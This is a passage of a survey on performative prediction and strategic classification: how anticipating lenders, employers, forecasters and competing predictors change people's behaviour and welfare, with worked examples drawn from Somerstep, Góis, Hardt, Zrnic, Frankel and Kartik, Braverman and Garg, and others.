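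Somerstep and colleagues prove that anticipation leads to a more skilled workforce. Their theorems assume that the test is informative but imperfect. At some threshold, a skilled worker's chance of passing must exceed an unskilled worker's by more than δ₁, and any given score must be more than δ₂ times as likely for a skilled worker as for an unskilled one, where both numbers are positive. The first theorem covers high wages. If M is the highest training cost, it requires that

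w > M/δ₁ and p₊ > p₋/(δ₁δ₂).

Every optimal policy then produces more skilled workers than every stable policy. An employer using a stable policy gets at most 1/(1 + δ₁) times the utility of one using an optimal policy, or at most two thirds as much if δ₁ = 0.5.

The second theorem covers low wages. Its conclusion includes the same increase in skill, but the employer's gain may be tiny. It requires p₋ to be less than δ₁δ₂ and p₊ to be large enough. As printed, these conditions also allow markets where the wage is so low that hardly anyone would train at any threshold. Both employers then hire nobody, and their workforces are equally unskilled. The proof uses a different condition, which excludes such markets by ensuring that hiring can be profitable.

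A weaker result, that anticipation never reduces the share of skilled workers, needs almost no conditions. Under any given hiring rule, an employer does better if more of its applicants are skilled, and a stable employer already uses the best rule for the applicants it has. If an anticipating employer had fewer skilled applicants, it would therefore do worse than the stable employer, even though it could have done equally well by copying the stable employer's rule.

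Somerstep and colleagues contrast their theorems with the trade-off between accuracy and burden that Milli and colleagues proved. But the theorems measure workers' welfare by the share who are skilled, which leaves out wages and training costs.

### Why more skill can leave workers worse off

The result generally reversed when Somerstep and colleagues measured welfare as wages minus training costs. They simulated a market in which skill varies continuously, the wage is flat and the cost of training rises with the square of the improvement. A worker counted as qualified if the employer would gain by hiring her. The optimal policy was always better for the employer and generally left more workers qualified, but workers' total welfare was higher under the stable policy. The same pattern mostly held in a second set of simulations, where competition between employers determined wages.

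The extreme case where a bad hire costs the employer nothing shows why. As long as some applicants are skilled, an employer that takes their skills as given will hire everyone. Nobody then has a reason to train, so the employer gains nothing, but every worker gets the full wage without paying for training, which is the best outcome the model allows for them. An employer that anticipates this response can do better by rejecting some applicants, because the risk of rejection makes others pay for training they didn't need before.

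The same thing can happen when bad hires are costly. Suppose a skilled worker passes a threshold θ with probability 1 − θ² and an unskilled one with probability (1 − θ)². The wage is 1, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A good hire is worth 1 to the employer, and a bad hire costs 0.25. This market has two stable policies.

| Policy | Threshold | Skilled workers | Employer's utility | Average wage income | Average training cost | Workers' utility |
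|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, lenient | 0.27 | 40% | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 0.43 | 49% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Stable, hires nobody | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the lenient stable policy, the optimal policy raises the share of skilled workers by nine percentage points and lowers workers' utility by a quarter. No worker gains, because the stricter threshold makes each worker less likely to get the job whether or not she trains. The workers lose more than the employer gains, although this would change if hiring decisions mattered three times as much to the employer.

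The third row shows the opposite case. If the employer believes that nobody is skilled, it hires nobody, so nobody trains and its belief is correct. An employer that anticipates how people will respond avoids this outcome by offering jobs to those who pass, and both sides gain.

So in this model, anticipation harms workers if the stable policy was more lenient than the optimal one and helps them if it was stricter. Which case applies depends largely on how much bad hires cost. In the example, if a bad hire costs as much as a good hire brings in, the lenient stable policy and the optimal one have the same threshold, 0.5. If a bad hire costs four times as much, the only stable policy is to hire nobody. The optimal threshold is then 0.75, at which 37.5% of workers train and their average utility is 0.13 instead of zero. The simulations in which workers were worse off therefore don't show that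 anticipation always harms them.

The optimal employer in these comparisons also knows in advance how workers will respond. A real employer would have to learn this from data that its own policy has affected. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model generalises when both the people in its training sample and the wider population react to its predictions. It finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, and illustrates the results with real data on assignments to job training.

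### Equal treatment of two groups

Coate and Loury designed their model to explain how two groups with the same abilities can end up with different skills. The employer can tell the groups apart and sets a threshold for each. In the example above, it could use the lenient threshold of 0.27 for group A and hire nobody from group B. Both policies are stable. In group A, 40% of workers train, and in group B nobody does, so the employer's data seem to justify treating the groups differently.

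Somerstep and colleagues prove that an anticipating employer avoids this under certain conditions. In the high-wage version, good and bad hires matter equally to the employer, the wage exceeds M/(1 − ε), and the test is nearly perfect, meaning that at some threshold the two types' chances of passing differ by more than 1 − ε. Some pair of stable policies then leaves a skill gap of more than 1 − c between the groups, where c limits how quickly the share of skilled workers that would justify a threshold changes with the threshold. Every optimal pair leaves a gap of less than ε. In a low-wage version with more technical conditions, optimal policies leave no gap, while some stable pair does.

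This is because the groups have the same costs and take the same test, and hiring from one doesn't affect the value of hiring from the other, so the employer faces the same problem twice. It may be stuck with a different stable answer for each group, but an employer looking for the best answer has no reason to choose differently for the two groups. In the example, it would use a threshold of 0.43 for both. Workers' average utility would rise from 0 to 0.45 in group B and fall from 0.61 to 0.45 in group A.

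These assumptions do not hold in the more complex market that Somerstep and colleagues simulated, where training costs more for the minority group and the value of hiring from one group depends on how much the employer hires from the other. The employer's best policy therefore need not treat the groups alike. In the simulations, optimal policies did not noticeably reduce discrimination compared with stable ones. They also did not raise skills in some of the markets where the employer had diminishing returns to hiring.

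An employer may still be able to bring about equality if that is its aim. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, consider demographic parity, here equal hiring rates, along with two other common fairness criteria:

- Separation requires equal hiring rates among workers who are equally productive.
- Sufficiency requires that hired workers from each group be equally productive on average, and likewise for rejected workers.

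No rule can generally satisfy any two of the three criteria unless its predictions are perfect or the groups are equally productive. In a fixed population, the employer cannot change how productive the groups are. But if its policy influences who trains, it can remove the conflict by making the groups equally productive. The paper proves that this is possible if the employer has enough freedom to set different policies for different groups.

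This result covers only the long run, not the transition to it. It also equalises productivity but not utility, so a group with higher training costs may pay more to reach the same level. The employer must also keep adjusting its policy to the population. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) found that no fixed rule for approving applicants maintained both profit and fairness once the population responded to its decisions.

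### Forecasts that people act on together

Workers in the hiring model respond to the employer but not to each other. When people respond to a forecast of an epidemic or an election, each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a *collective risk dilemma*, a game in which a group avoids a disaster only if enough of its members contribute.

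Everyone starts with an endowment B, and cooperating costs a fraction c of it. If at least a share T of the group cooperates, everyone keeps the rest. If not, they lose everything with probability r, which is greater than c. Cooperating raises a person's expected payoff, by (r − c)B, only if she is *pivotal*, meaning that exactly one more cooperator is needed. Otherwise she loses cB, because the group either succeeds without her or fails despite her effort.

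A public forecast gives the probability that each person will cooperate. Each person also has her own expectation of what others will do, and her trust τ is the probability she assigns to the forecast being the better guide. After every round she updates it by Bayes' rule:

new τ = τ · L(forecast) / [τ · L(forecast) + (1 − τ) · L(own expectation)],

where L is the probability that each source had given to what her neighbours actually did. For example, suppose she starts with a trust of 0.5. The forecast gave her only neighbour a 90% chance of cooperating, while she expected 80%. If he cooperates, her trust rises to 0.53. If he defects, it falls to 0.33. She cooperates in the next round if her estimate of the chance that she is pivotal, weighted by her trust in each source, is above c/r.

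Góis and colleagues first assume that everyone trusts the forecast completely and belongs to one large group. The forecaster retrains for accuracy, which here means predicting that everyone will do what they did last time. For example, a group of ten might need five cooperators.

- If the forecast is that five particular people will cooperate, each of them is pivotal and cooperates. The others see that five is enough and defect. The forecast is correct, and the group succeeds.
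- If the forecast is that seven will cooperate, nobody is pivotal, so everyone defects. The next forecast is that nobody will cooperate, and from then on nobody does.
- If the forecast is that four will cooperate, each of the other six thinks she is the missing fifth and cooperates, while the original four defect. The group succeeds once with six cooperators. The next forecast is therefore six, so nobody is pivotal and cooperation collapses.

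Only a first forecast of exactly five leads to lasting success. If every forecast from zero to ten is equally likely at first, the group ends with no cooperation in ten cases out of eleven. A group of 100 people that needs 50 cooperators ends with no cooperation in 100 cases out of 101. Góis and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of starting distributions, a group of N people ends with no cooperation with probability at least 1 − O(1/N), so the chance of success shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, up to a constant factor.

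With B = 1, r = 0.5 and c = 0.3, average welfare is 0.85 when exactly half the group cooperates and 0.5 when nobody does. Welfare would be even lower if a few people cooperated in vain, but Góis and colleagues treat that cost as negligible and describe zero cooperation as minimising welfare. The forecast is perfectly accurate in both outcomes, so optimising only for accuracy does not favour the better one.

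The theorem depends on full trust and a single group. In simulations with networks, where each person's group is herself and her neighbours, retraining also led mostly to low cooperation, and more so in larger networks. The larger networks often cycled instead of settling down.

Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to success. Suppose three people stand in a row, each has a group made up of herself and her immediate neighbours, and every group needs two thirds of its members to cooperate. The people at the ends have groups of two, so both members must cooperate. The middle person has a group of three, which needs only two cooperators. All three groups succeed only if everyone cooperates, but if the middle person expects both neighbours to cooperate, she will defect because her group doesn't need her. The forecaster can get her to cooperate only by understating the chance that one of them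 will, and each time it does so she trusts it less. Góis and colleagues show that, unless the forecaster is very patient, the forecasts that maximise welfare make her trust rise and fall. In one version, when she trusts the forecaster too little to be influenced, it correctly predicts a round in which everyone defects. She had expected her neighbours to cooperate, so her trust jumps and the forecaster can influence her again.

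Góis and colleagues trained neural networks to make the forecasts for larger networks of 20 people over 20 rounds. Training for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the required share was as low as 20% or 30%. Training for welfare produced much more success but less accurate forecasts. When half of each group had to cooperate, training for both goals produced a range of compromises between the two. To do this, the forecaster had to know how people form trust and make decisions, which a real forecaster would know only roughly.

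Góis and colleagues don't consider it ethical to publish a forecast that one knows to be wrong. But when several forecasts would each come true if published, the forecaster can't avoid influencing which outcome occurs. They discuss two views from the philosopher Khosrowi (2023). One is that a forecaster should look for stable and accurate predictions. This may seem neutral, but in this game it usually leads to the worse outcome. The other is that we should also judge a forecast by its consequences, such as the deaths it prevents, which requires a moral judgement about which consequences matter.

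Stable predictions are getting easier to find. Earlier proofs that retraining leads to stability required predictions to have only a weak and smooth effect on the population. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove this restriction by letting the learner choose at random among the models it has used. They prove that, however the population responds, this mixture becomes stable under any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight.

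For example, suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above ½ and 1 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and a learner that fits only the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A learner that forecasts the average of all past outcomes will hover around ½, and a mixture of its forecasts is nearly stable. Farina and Perdomo present this as a reason common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. But stability concerns only the learner's loss. This also limits the proof in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) that predictors which look accurate on the data they have shaped are stable.

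### How much power does the learner have?

The optimal employer benefits from anticipation only because its policy changes what workers do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this influence. Let z(u) be the current data of a participant u, and z_f(u) what they would be if the firm took the action f, such as deploying a new model. The firm's *performative power* is

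P = sup over f of the average over all u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how different two data points are. It is the largest average change the firm could cause by any action available to it. To measure it, one has to choose whose behaviour matters and which changes to count. For a video platform, for instance, the participants could be viewers, with the change measured in hours spent watching a certain kind of content, or they could be the people who make the videos.

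Performative power limits how much a learner can gain by anticipating responses. If θ_SL is the model that ordinary training on past data produces, and θ_PO is the optimal one, then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where PR is the performative risk and L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. A firm with little power therefore can't do much better than train on the data it has. A powerful firm can also *steer* people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable.

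In strategic classification, the learner's power comes from what agents are willing to spend, which depends on their alternatives. Suppose the first invented lender's applicants could get a loan elsewhere that is worth 0.6 to them, so that the lender's own loan, worth 1, is only 0.4 better. Faking a point costs 0.05, so applicants will fake at most 8 points instead of 20, and the most accurate cut-off falls from 70 to 58. The lender still makes no mistakes, while social burden falls from 0.20 to about 0.03. Personalising decisions, by contrast, increases the learner's power. Hardt and colleagues prove that power is greatest when a firm can set a different rule for each person, because it can then push everyone as far as they are willing to go.

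Competition can remove this power. In another of their models, two firms offer the same service, and each applicant goes to the firm that offers her more. A firm gains as much from accepting a qualified applicant as it loses from accepting an unqualified one, and it won't choose a rule that loses money overall. If one firm's threshold leaves it a profit, the other can attract its applicants with a slightly lower threshold. At equilibrium, both firms use the lowest threshold that doesn't lose money, and neither has any performative power.

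Applicants then face little burden, but at equilibrium the firms accept unqualified people until the losses cancel out the profit from qualified ones. In the first invented lender's market, where half the applicants would default, lenders would break even only when they lent to everyone. If defaulting does lasting harm to borrowers, lending to everyone could leave many of them worse off than a strict monopolist would.

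Hardt and colleagues show that when people choose among competing firms at random, each firm's influence on the population shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the equilibrium approaches a stable model. If the firms colluded, they would choose the optimal model. The same reasoning applies to hiring. An employer that is one of hundreds has little reason to set a standard that makes people train, because most of those who train will work for someone else. When the stable standard is lenient, competition may therefore spare workers the burden of training but leave them less skilled.

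One can estimate a lower limit for performative power without defining the market or knowing the firm's aims. Hardt and colleagues do this with a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared the first and second advertising slots. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21% over the average rate in the second slot. A search engine that can swap the two therefore has at least this much power over what people click on, provided that the adverts one person sees don't affect what others do. But performative power measures influence, not harm. To show harm, Hardt and colleagues say, one has to choose a measure of change that reflects what people lose and argue separately that the change harms them.

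### Better predictors, worse service

When providers compete for users who want correct predictions, better data can lead to worse results for those users, even though they can leave a provider that predicts wrongly for them. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show this in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*. In their model, several providers each choose a predictor to win as many users as possible. Users choose a provider that predicts correctly for them, and choose at random if there are several or none.

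Suppose there are three providers, and 60% of users have label 1 and 40% have label 0. At first, the providers can't tell users apart. A single provider would predict 1 for everyone and be wrong 40% of the time. If all three predicted 1, each would get a third of the users, so one of them can do better by predicting 0 and winning the 40% whom the others get wrong. Each user then chooses a provider that predicts her label correctly.

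Now suppose better data divide users into two equally large types, and 40% of the first type and 80% of the second have the label 1. A single provider's error would fall from 40% to 30%. With three providers, users of the first type are still offered both predictions. For the second type, all three providers predict 1, because a provider that predicted 0 would win only 20% of these users instead of a third. All three are therefore wrong about that 20%, who are 10% of all users, so better data raise the error that users experience from 0 to 10%.

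More generally, let α(x) be the lowest error rate that a single provider could achieve for users with features x. With two possible labels and m equally reputable providers, the share of users who end up with a wrong prediction is

E[α(x) · 1{α(x) < 1/m}].

If α(x) is above 1/m, the minority is large enough for some provider to serve it, and no user with those features gets a wrong prediction. Below 1/m, all providers make the same prediction, which is wrong for the minority. With three providers, users' error jumps from zero to about a third as α(x) falls past one third, then declines as better data lower α(x) further. This jump can't happen with two providers of equal reputation, because α(x) is never above one half.

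Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with real images. Simulated providers competed to classify pictures from a standard dataset, using features from neural networks of different quality. Better features reduced the error of a single provider but sometimes increased the error that users experienced under competition. Users could make some mistakes in choosing a provider, so the effect doesn't require perfect choice, but they must be able to tell roughly which provider is right about them. This is plausible for film recommendations, which people can judge for themselves, but much less plausible for medical diagnoses.

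Competition can still benefit users. In the example with better data, 10% of users get a wrong prediction, compared with 30% under a single provider. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) also reports that, in experiments with artificial and real data, competition between classifiers stabilised quickly and was usually efficient and favourable to users. But when providers maximised their accuracy and ignored their competitors, both they and their users could lose. If every provider trains the most accurate model on the same data, the models will tend to make the same mistakes, and users will gain little from having a choice.

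## Can a change of timing, precision or disclosure help both sides?

Without collecting better data, a learner can change how often it updates its rule, how sharply the rule responds to people's features, and how much it tells them. Some of these changes leave both sides better off, but most of those work only if the learner can stick to a policy that it will later have an incentive to abandon.

### Letting the agents move first

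In the standard game, the learner publishes a rule and the agents respond at once. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides adapt gradually and shows that the slower side becomes the leader. Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week, while the spam filter retrains every couple of hours. An email that beats only the current filter does little for the spammers, because the filter will soon change. They do better with emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted to them. The spammers are therefore the leader, and the filter responds to what they choose.

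Some ride-sharing drivers already treat algorithms this way. According to research cited by Zrnic and colleagues, they log off together, wait for the platform to register a shortage and raise fares, and then log back on.

The theory only requires the agents to be no-regret learners, like the learner in Farina and Perdomo's proof, rather than perfectly rational. The two sides converge to the usual Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the learner leads, if the learner updates much more slowly than the agents, and to the equilibrium in which the agents lead if it updates much faster. A fast learner also has an easier job, because it only has to retrain on the latest data. A slow learner has to find out how agents respond, which it can do by deploying slightly different rules and comparing the losses.

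Zrnic and colleagues work out who benefits in a linear regression. In its simplest form, each agent has one feature with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and her outcome is equal to her original feature. The learner predicts the outcome as θ times the feature it sees. Agents want high predictions, and each can raise her feature by up to 2 without changing her outcome. If all of them raise it by s, their average score is θs, and the learner's loss is

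½[(1 − θ)² + s²θ²].

The first term is the loss from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the loss from the inflated scores.

When the learner leads, agents raise their features by the full 2 whatever positive weight it chooses. Its best weight is then 0.2. When the agents lead, they know that the learner will respond to a shift of s with a weight of 1/(1 + s²), so their average score will be

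s/(1 + s²).

| Agents' shift | Learner's weight | Agents' average score | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The agents' score is highest at a shift of 1. Beyond that, the learner cuts the feature's weight so much that further inflation lowers their scores. Agents who lead therefore choose a shift of 1. Compared with the last row, where the learner leads, they manipulate half as much, their average score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the learner's loss falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

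If agents could shift their features by at most 1, the order of play would make no difference. Their score rises as they inflate their features up to that limit, so they would shift by the full 1 whichever side moved first.

The example depends on two simplifications. The first is that the learner's regression has no constant term. Since everyone inflates by the same amount, a learner with a constant term could subtract that amount and make no mistakes, whether it or the agents led. The agents' average score would be 0 however much they inflated, so they would have no reason to inflate if they led. If the learner led, each agent would still inflate by 2, only to keep up with the others. Changing the order of play could still save effort, but it would no longer make the learner more accurate.

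The second, more serious simplification is that Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as a single player. When everyone else shifts by 1 and the weight is 0.5, an individual who shifts by 2 raises her own score by 0.5, and her data barely affect the next rule. If everyone reasons this way, they all shift by 2 again. Holding back works only for agents who can coordinate, as the drivers did, or for a few large agents.

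Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard classification method. Neither side does worse when the agents lead, whatever the original data look like. In simulations, both sides did clearly better with the agents leading when agents could change their features a lot and no more than half of them were qualified. The order of play made no difference when agents had little room to manipulate or when nine in ten were qualified. However, only unqualified agents can manipulate in this model, and the agents' payoff counts only the gains of those unqualified agents. The benefit to agents is therefore a benefit to people the learner wants to reject, and the theorem doesn't establish whether qualified agents gain too.

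Frequent retraining is not enough by itself, because agents must also look ahead to the learner's response. In a simulation from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), agents respond only to the current rule, and the learner then refits its regression to the latest data. The original regression has a squared loss of about 0.27 without manipulation and 3,961 with it. The loss is 626, 4,332 and 619 after the first three rounds of retraining, and 11,612 after 1,000 rounds. The learner fits each new rule to the behaviour that the previous one produced, and agents then game the new rule.

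A learner that lets agents lead doesn't have to commit to a rule, but it must know how fast agents adapt, and they must be able to rely on it to keep retraining quickly. Zrnic and colleagues leave open what happens if agents choose their own pace. If both sides want to lead, both may slow down, possibly until neither moves. Zrnic and colleagues also leave open which order is better in other learning problems, and how reversing the order would affect people in ways the two loss functions don't measure.

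### Giving less weight to what people can manipulate

In the regression example, the learner gains nothing by leading because agents inflate their features by 2 however little weight the features have. More often, people put more effort into a feature when it has more weight, so a learner can reduce gaming by giving the feature less weight.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this for graded decisions such as an interest rate, a search ranking or the size of a scholarship. Each agent has a natural level η, which the learner wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. If the learner's decision is w times the observed feature x plus a constant, then in the simplest version of the model

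x = η + wγ.

If everyone had the same gaming ability, the learner could subtract the same amount from each person's x and recover η. Because gaming ability varies, the learner can't tell a strong student from a weaker one with a good tutor. The more weight the learner puts on x, the more the differences in x reflect tutoring.

In the main numerical example, η and γ are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1. With the best constant, the learner's squared loss works out as

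(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to η, and the second is the loss from responding to differences in gaming ability. An agent's cost of gaming is proportional to w², so the table gives it relative to the cost at the fixed point.

| Learner's policy | Weight | Learner's loss | Cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 75 |
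| Retrains until the weight is stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 100 |
| Expects no gaming | 1 | 1.00 | 215 |

A learner that expects no gaming does no better than one that ignores the feature. Retraining lowers the weight to a fixed point of 0.68, the counterpart of a performatively stable model. If the learner lowers the weight further, to 0.59, its loss falls by 9% and the agents' cost of gaming falls by a quarter.

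At the fixed point, the rule already uses the data as well as possible, so reducing the weight slightly barely worsens its use of the data. The reduction also makes agents game less, which makes the data more informative. For small reductions, this gain is larger than the loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that, under their assumptions, the best weight is always below the fixed point.

Agents also gain on average. They spend less on gaming but get the same decisions on average, because the constant adjusts to keep the average decision correct under both rules. However, a flatter rule moves all decisions closer to the average, which hurts people with a high natural level and helps those with a low one. Among people with an average natural level, the model's payoffs imply that only those with more than twice the average gaming ability lose.

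In the theorem of Milli and colleagues, by contrast, the learner gains accuracy by becoming stricter, which leaves agents worse off. The results differ because agents in that theorem all have the same cost function, so a strict enough threshold can exclude exactly those who are unqualified. When some agents can game more easily than others, effort separates the qualified from the unqualified less well, and the learner gains by discouraging it.

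The learner must commit to the lower weight, because once agents game less, a regression on the new data gives a weight of 0.74. If the learner adopts that weight, agents game more, and it ends up back at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point too, because a bank that ignored some of the information in credit scores would lose out to banks that used it. They suggest that a government could improve decisions by requiring flatter rules.

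The advice can also reverse if the learner values gaming ability. A student who is good at preparing for tests may also be good at preparing for university exams. In the numerical example, the learner should raise the weight above the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it wants to predict. A higher weight may also be better if the learner values the effort itself, as a firm might when the feature is an employee's output. If the learner cares about what agents spend, the case for a flatter rule is stronger.

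### A score that hides its ingredients

A lender that can't commit to ignoring information may still be able to avoid seeing it. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models an intermediary, such as the credit-scoring company FICO, that observes several features of a borrower and combines them into one score. The lender sees only the score and then makes whatever decision it likes.

The most accurate score gives some features less weight than the lender would, to discourage people from manipulating them. It gives others more weight, so that the score is still right on average. A feature loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to manipulate it. For instance, a credit score might rely less on how much of their credit limit people use and more on the length of their credit history. People can reduce the first by spreading their spending across several cards. The lender would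 like to correct the weights afterwards, but it can't separate the features once the score has combined them.

Ball compares this arrangement with two others. In one, there is no intermediary, and the lender sees every feature but can't commit to anything. In the other, the lender can commit to a decision for every combination of features. Under linear rules, the more the lender can commit, the less information it loses to manipulation. Full commitment also gives every feature a smaller weight than a score does, which lowers borrowers' average manipulation costs, at least when a condition on the correlations between features holds. A lender that can't make such a commitment should therefore want to see less data. Borrowers who are unusually good at manipulating the features that lose weight have reason to object.

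### Accepting people by chance

A learner that can only say yes or no can still get the effect of a flatter slope by making the *probability* of acceptance rise gradually. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg give an example in which half the agents have a feature of 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have a feature of 2 and are qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. No higher feature exists, so a fixed rule can't set a bar out of reach of the unqualified agents. It can only treat everyone alike, which is 50% accurate. If the learner instead accepts everyone at 2 and half of those at 1, moving up would raise an agent's chance by 0.5 and cost 0.5, so nobody moves and the accuracy is 75%.

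Braverman and Garg define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified agents spend, averaged over everyone. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a rule that nobody games can achieve the highest efficiency. The proof replaces any given rule with a random one that accepts each agent with probability equal to the best payoff she could get under the old rule. An agent who would have spent 0.4 to be sure of acceptance now gets in with probability 0.6 and spends nothing.

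In this construction, an agent who maximises benefit minus cost is exactly as well off under the new rule as under the old one, although the theorem itself doesn't state this. The agent saves effort, but a lower chance of acceptance offsets the whole saving. The learner gains if these lower chances keep out enough unqualified people.

The two sides could share the gain in the example of the first invented lender, whose applicants pay 0.05 to fake a point. Suppose the lender replaces a cut-off of 60 with a chance of acceptance that rises evenly from 0 at a score of 40 to 1 at a score of 60. Each extra point then raises an applicant's chance by 0.05, which equals the cost of faking it, so nobody fakes.

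| Rule | Accuracy | Effort qualified agents spend | Utility of qualified agents | Aggregate agent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Chance rising from 40 to 60 | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Cut-off of 65 | 95% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Cut-off of 70 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The random rule is as good for applicants as a cut-off of 60 and as accurate as a cut-off of 65. But a lender that cares only about accuracy would still choose a fixed cut-off of 70. Randomising helps applicants here only if the lender gives some weight to their effort or is required to. Even then, among applicants who start at 55, a quarter would repay but by chance don't get a loan, although they have the same scores as others who do.

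Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider accuracy alone. They show that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, since a fixed rule is a random one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and that under certain conditions it is more accurate. They also prove that the learner's error approaches the best possible error at the same rate as in ordinary classification, so randomising doesn't slow down learning from data. For graded decisions, Ball finds that random linear scores do no better than fixed ones. This makes sense because a graded rule can already respond as gradually as the learner likes.

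The lender again has difficulty committing to its rule, because once nobody fakes, it sees everyone's true score and could avoid all mistakes by accepting exactly those at 50 or above. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the learner can gain by breaking its promise after agents have responded. The law may also require a learner to treat identical applicants identically. If applicants can try several lenders, the lenders must coordinate their randomising, because someone with a 50% chance at each of two lenders would otherwise have a 75% chance of getting a loan from at least one.

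### Using noisier data

Braverman and Garg propose adding noise to the data instead of the decision. If the learner sees only a rough version of each agent's true signal, a fixed cut-off on what it sees works like a random rule on the true signal. In the example with two types, suppose that half of those at 1 appear to be at 2. A learner that accepts everyone who appears to be at 2 then gets the same 75% accuracy, and nobody has a reason to game. This doesn't rely on the learner keeping a promise, because it lacks the information it would need to break one. A regulator could create such noise by restricting what data a lender or university may use.

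Here agents know the rule and effort is not worthwhile for them. With the noise in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, agents misjudge the rule and may waste effort as a result.

Noise can also make a single rule fairer to two groups that are equally qualified but have different costs of gaming. In one of Braverman and Garg's models, if the costs aren't too far apart, the threshold that maximises overall accuracy is less accurate for the smaller group, whether its costs are higher or lower. This is because the larger group counts for more in overall accuracy. If the data are noisy enough to deter both groups from gaming, the difference in costs no longer matters, and the rule is equally accurate for both.

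Noisier data can also make the learner more accurate. In an example with two equally large groups, gaming is ten times as hard for one group as for the other. If nobody gamed and the data were exact, the learner would be more accurate than if it rejected everyone. It gets about 88% of this advantage with exact data and gaming, and about 91% with noisy data and no gaming. The difference is small, and Braverman and Garg prove only that such cases exist. Too much noise would make the data useless, and qualified people close to the cut-off may be rejected by chance.

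### Coarser grades and lotteries for limited places

When places are limited, an applicant's result depends on her rank, so one person's effort makes it harder for others to get in, and much of the effort cancels out.

Suppose students' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a student with ability a needs effort s/a to score s. The effort teaches her nothing. Colleges differ in quality, and each student gets a place worth as much as her rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. In equilibrium, a student with ability a scores a²/2 and gets a place worth a, but she exerts effort a/2, which cancels half the value of her place.

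Now suppose the examiners report exact ranks only for the top half and give everyone else the same grade. Colleges fill the less desirable places at random, so each student in the lower half can expect a place worth 0.25 and has no reason to make any effort. Before the change, the best student in this half got 0.25 after subtracting her effort, and the others got less. On average, students in the lower half now get twice as much. Nothing changes for the top half, because the score needed to get out of the lower half stays the same. No student is worse off, but the less desirable colleges can no longer choose the better of their applicants.

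Using data on admissions in Turkey, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* that giving a large share of the lowest-scoring students the same grade would leave no student worse off. The result depends on the mix of students. If the lower half had many weak students and few strong ones, the strongest of them would lose by sharing a grade with the rest, and students just above them would have to work harder to avoid the shared grade.

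A lottery can also help students when all places are equally good. Suppose there are places for a quarter of the students, each worth 1. If the top quarter get in, competition pushes the required score up to 0.75, and those who get in spend 0.86 on average to reach it. If the college instead draws lots among the top half, the required score falls to 0.25, and students in that half spend 0.35 on average for an even chance of a place. Students' average utility more than doubles, and again none of them is worse off. The college is worse off, because the average ability of the students it admits falls from 0.875 to 0.75.

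Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) study such trade-offs between applicants, schools and society in *Strategic Ranking*, where the reward depends on an applicant's rank after everyone has made an effort. They find that randomising the reward can narrow the welfare gap between applicants with more and fewer resources, and give more disadvantaged applicants access to places. Randomised rewards and coarser grades are both less attractive if studying for the test makes people better students, because they then discourage some effort that was worth making.

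Whoever runs the test must be able to withhold exact scores permanently. Colleges would like to see the scores, and the highest scorers within a grade could gain by showing theirs. If students could prove their scores, these top scorers would do so first. That would lower the average score of the remaining students in the grade, giving the next highest scorers a reason to reveal theirs too.

### Keeping the rule secret

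Secrecy would be a simpler way to prevent gaming if applicants knew nothing about the rule. The first invented lender could then use a cut-off of 50, make no mistakes and cause no wasted effort. But people usually know something. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a German campaign that collected people's data to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit score. The paper studies a learner that keeps its rule secret but defends itself against gaming as if the rule were public. Agents estimate the rule from the results of people they know and respond to their estimate.

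Small errors in that estimate can do great damage. Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 70, which classifies every applicant correctly when they know the cut-off.

| What applicants think the cut-off is | Accuracy | Utility of qualified agents |
|---|---|---|
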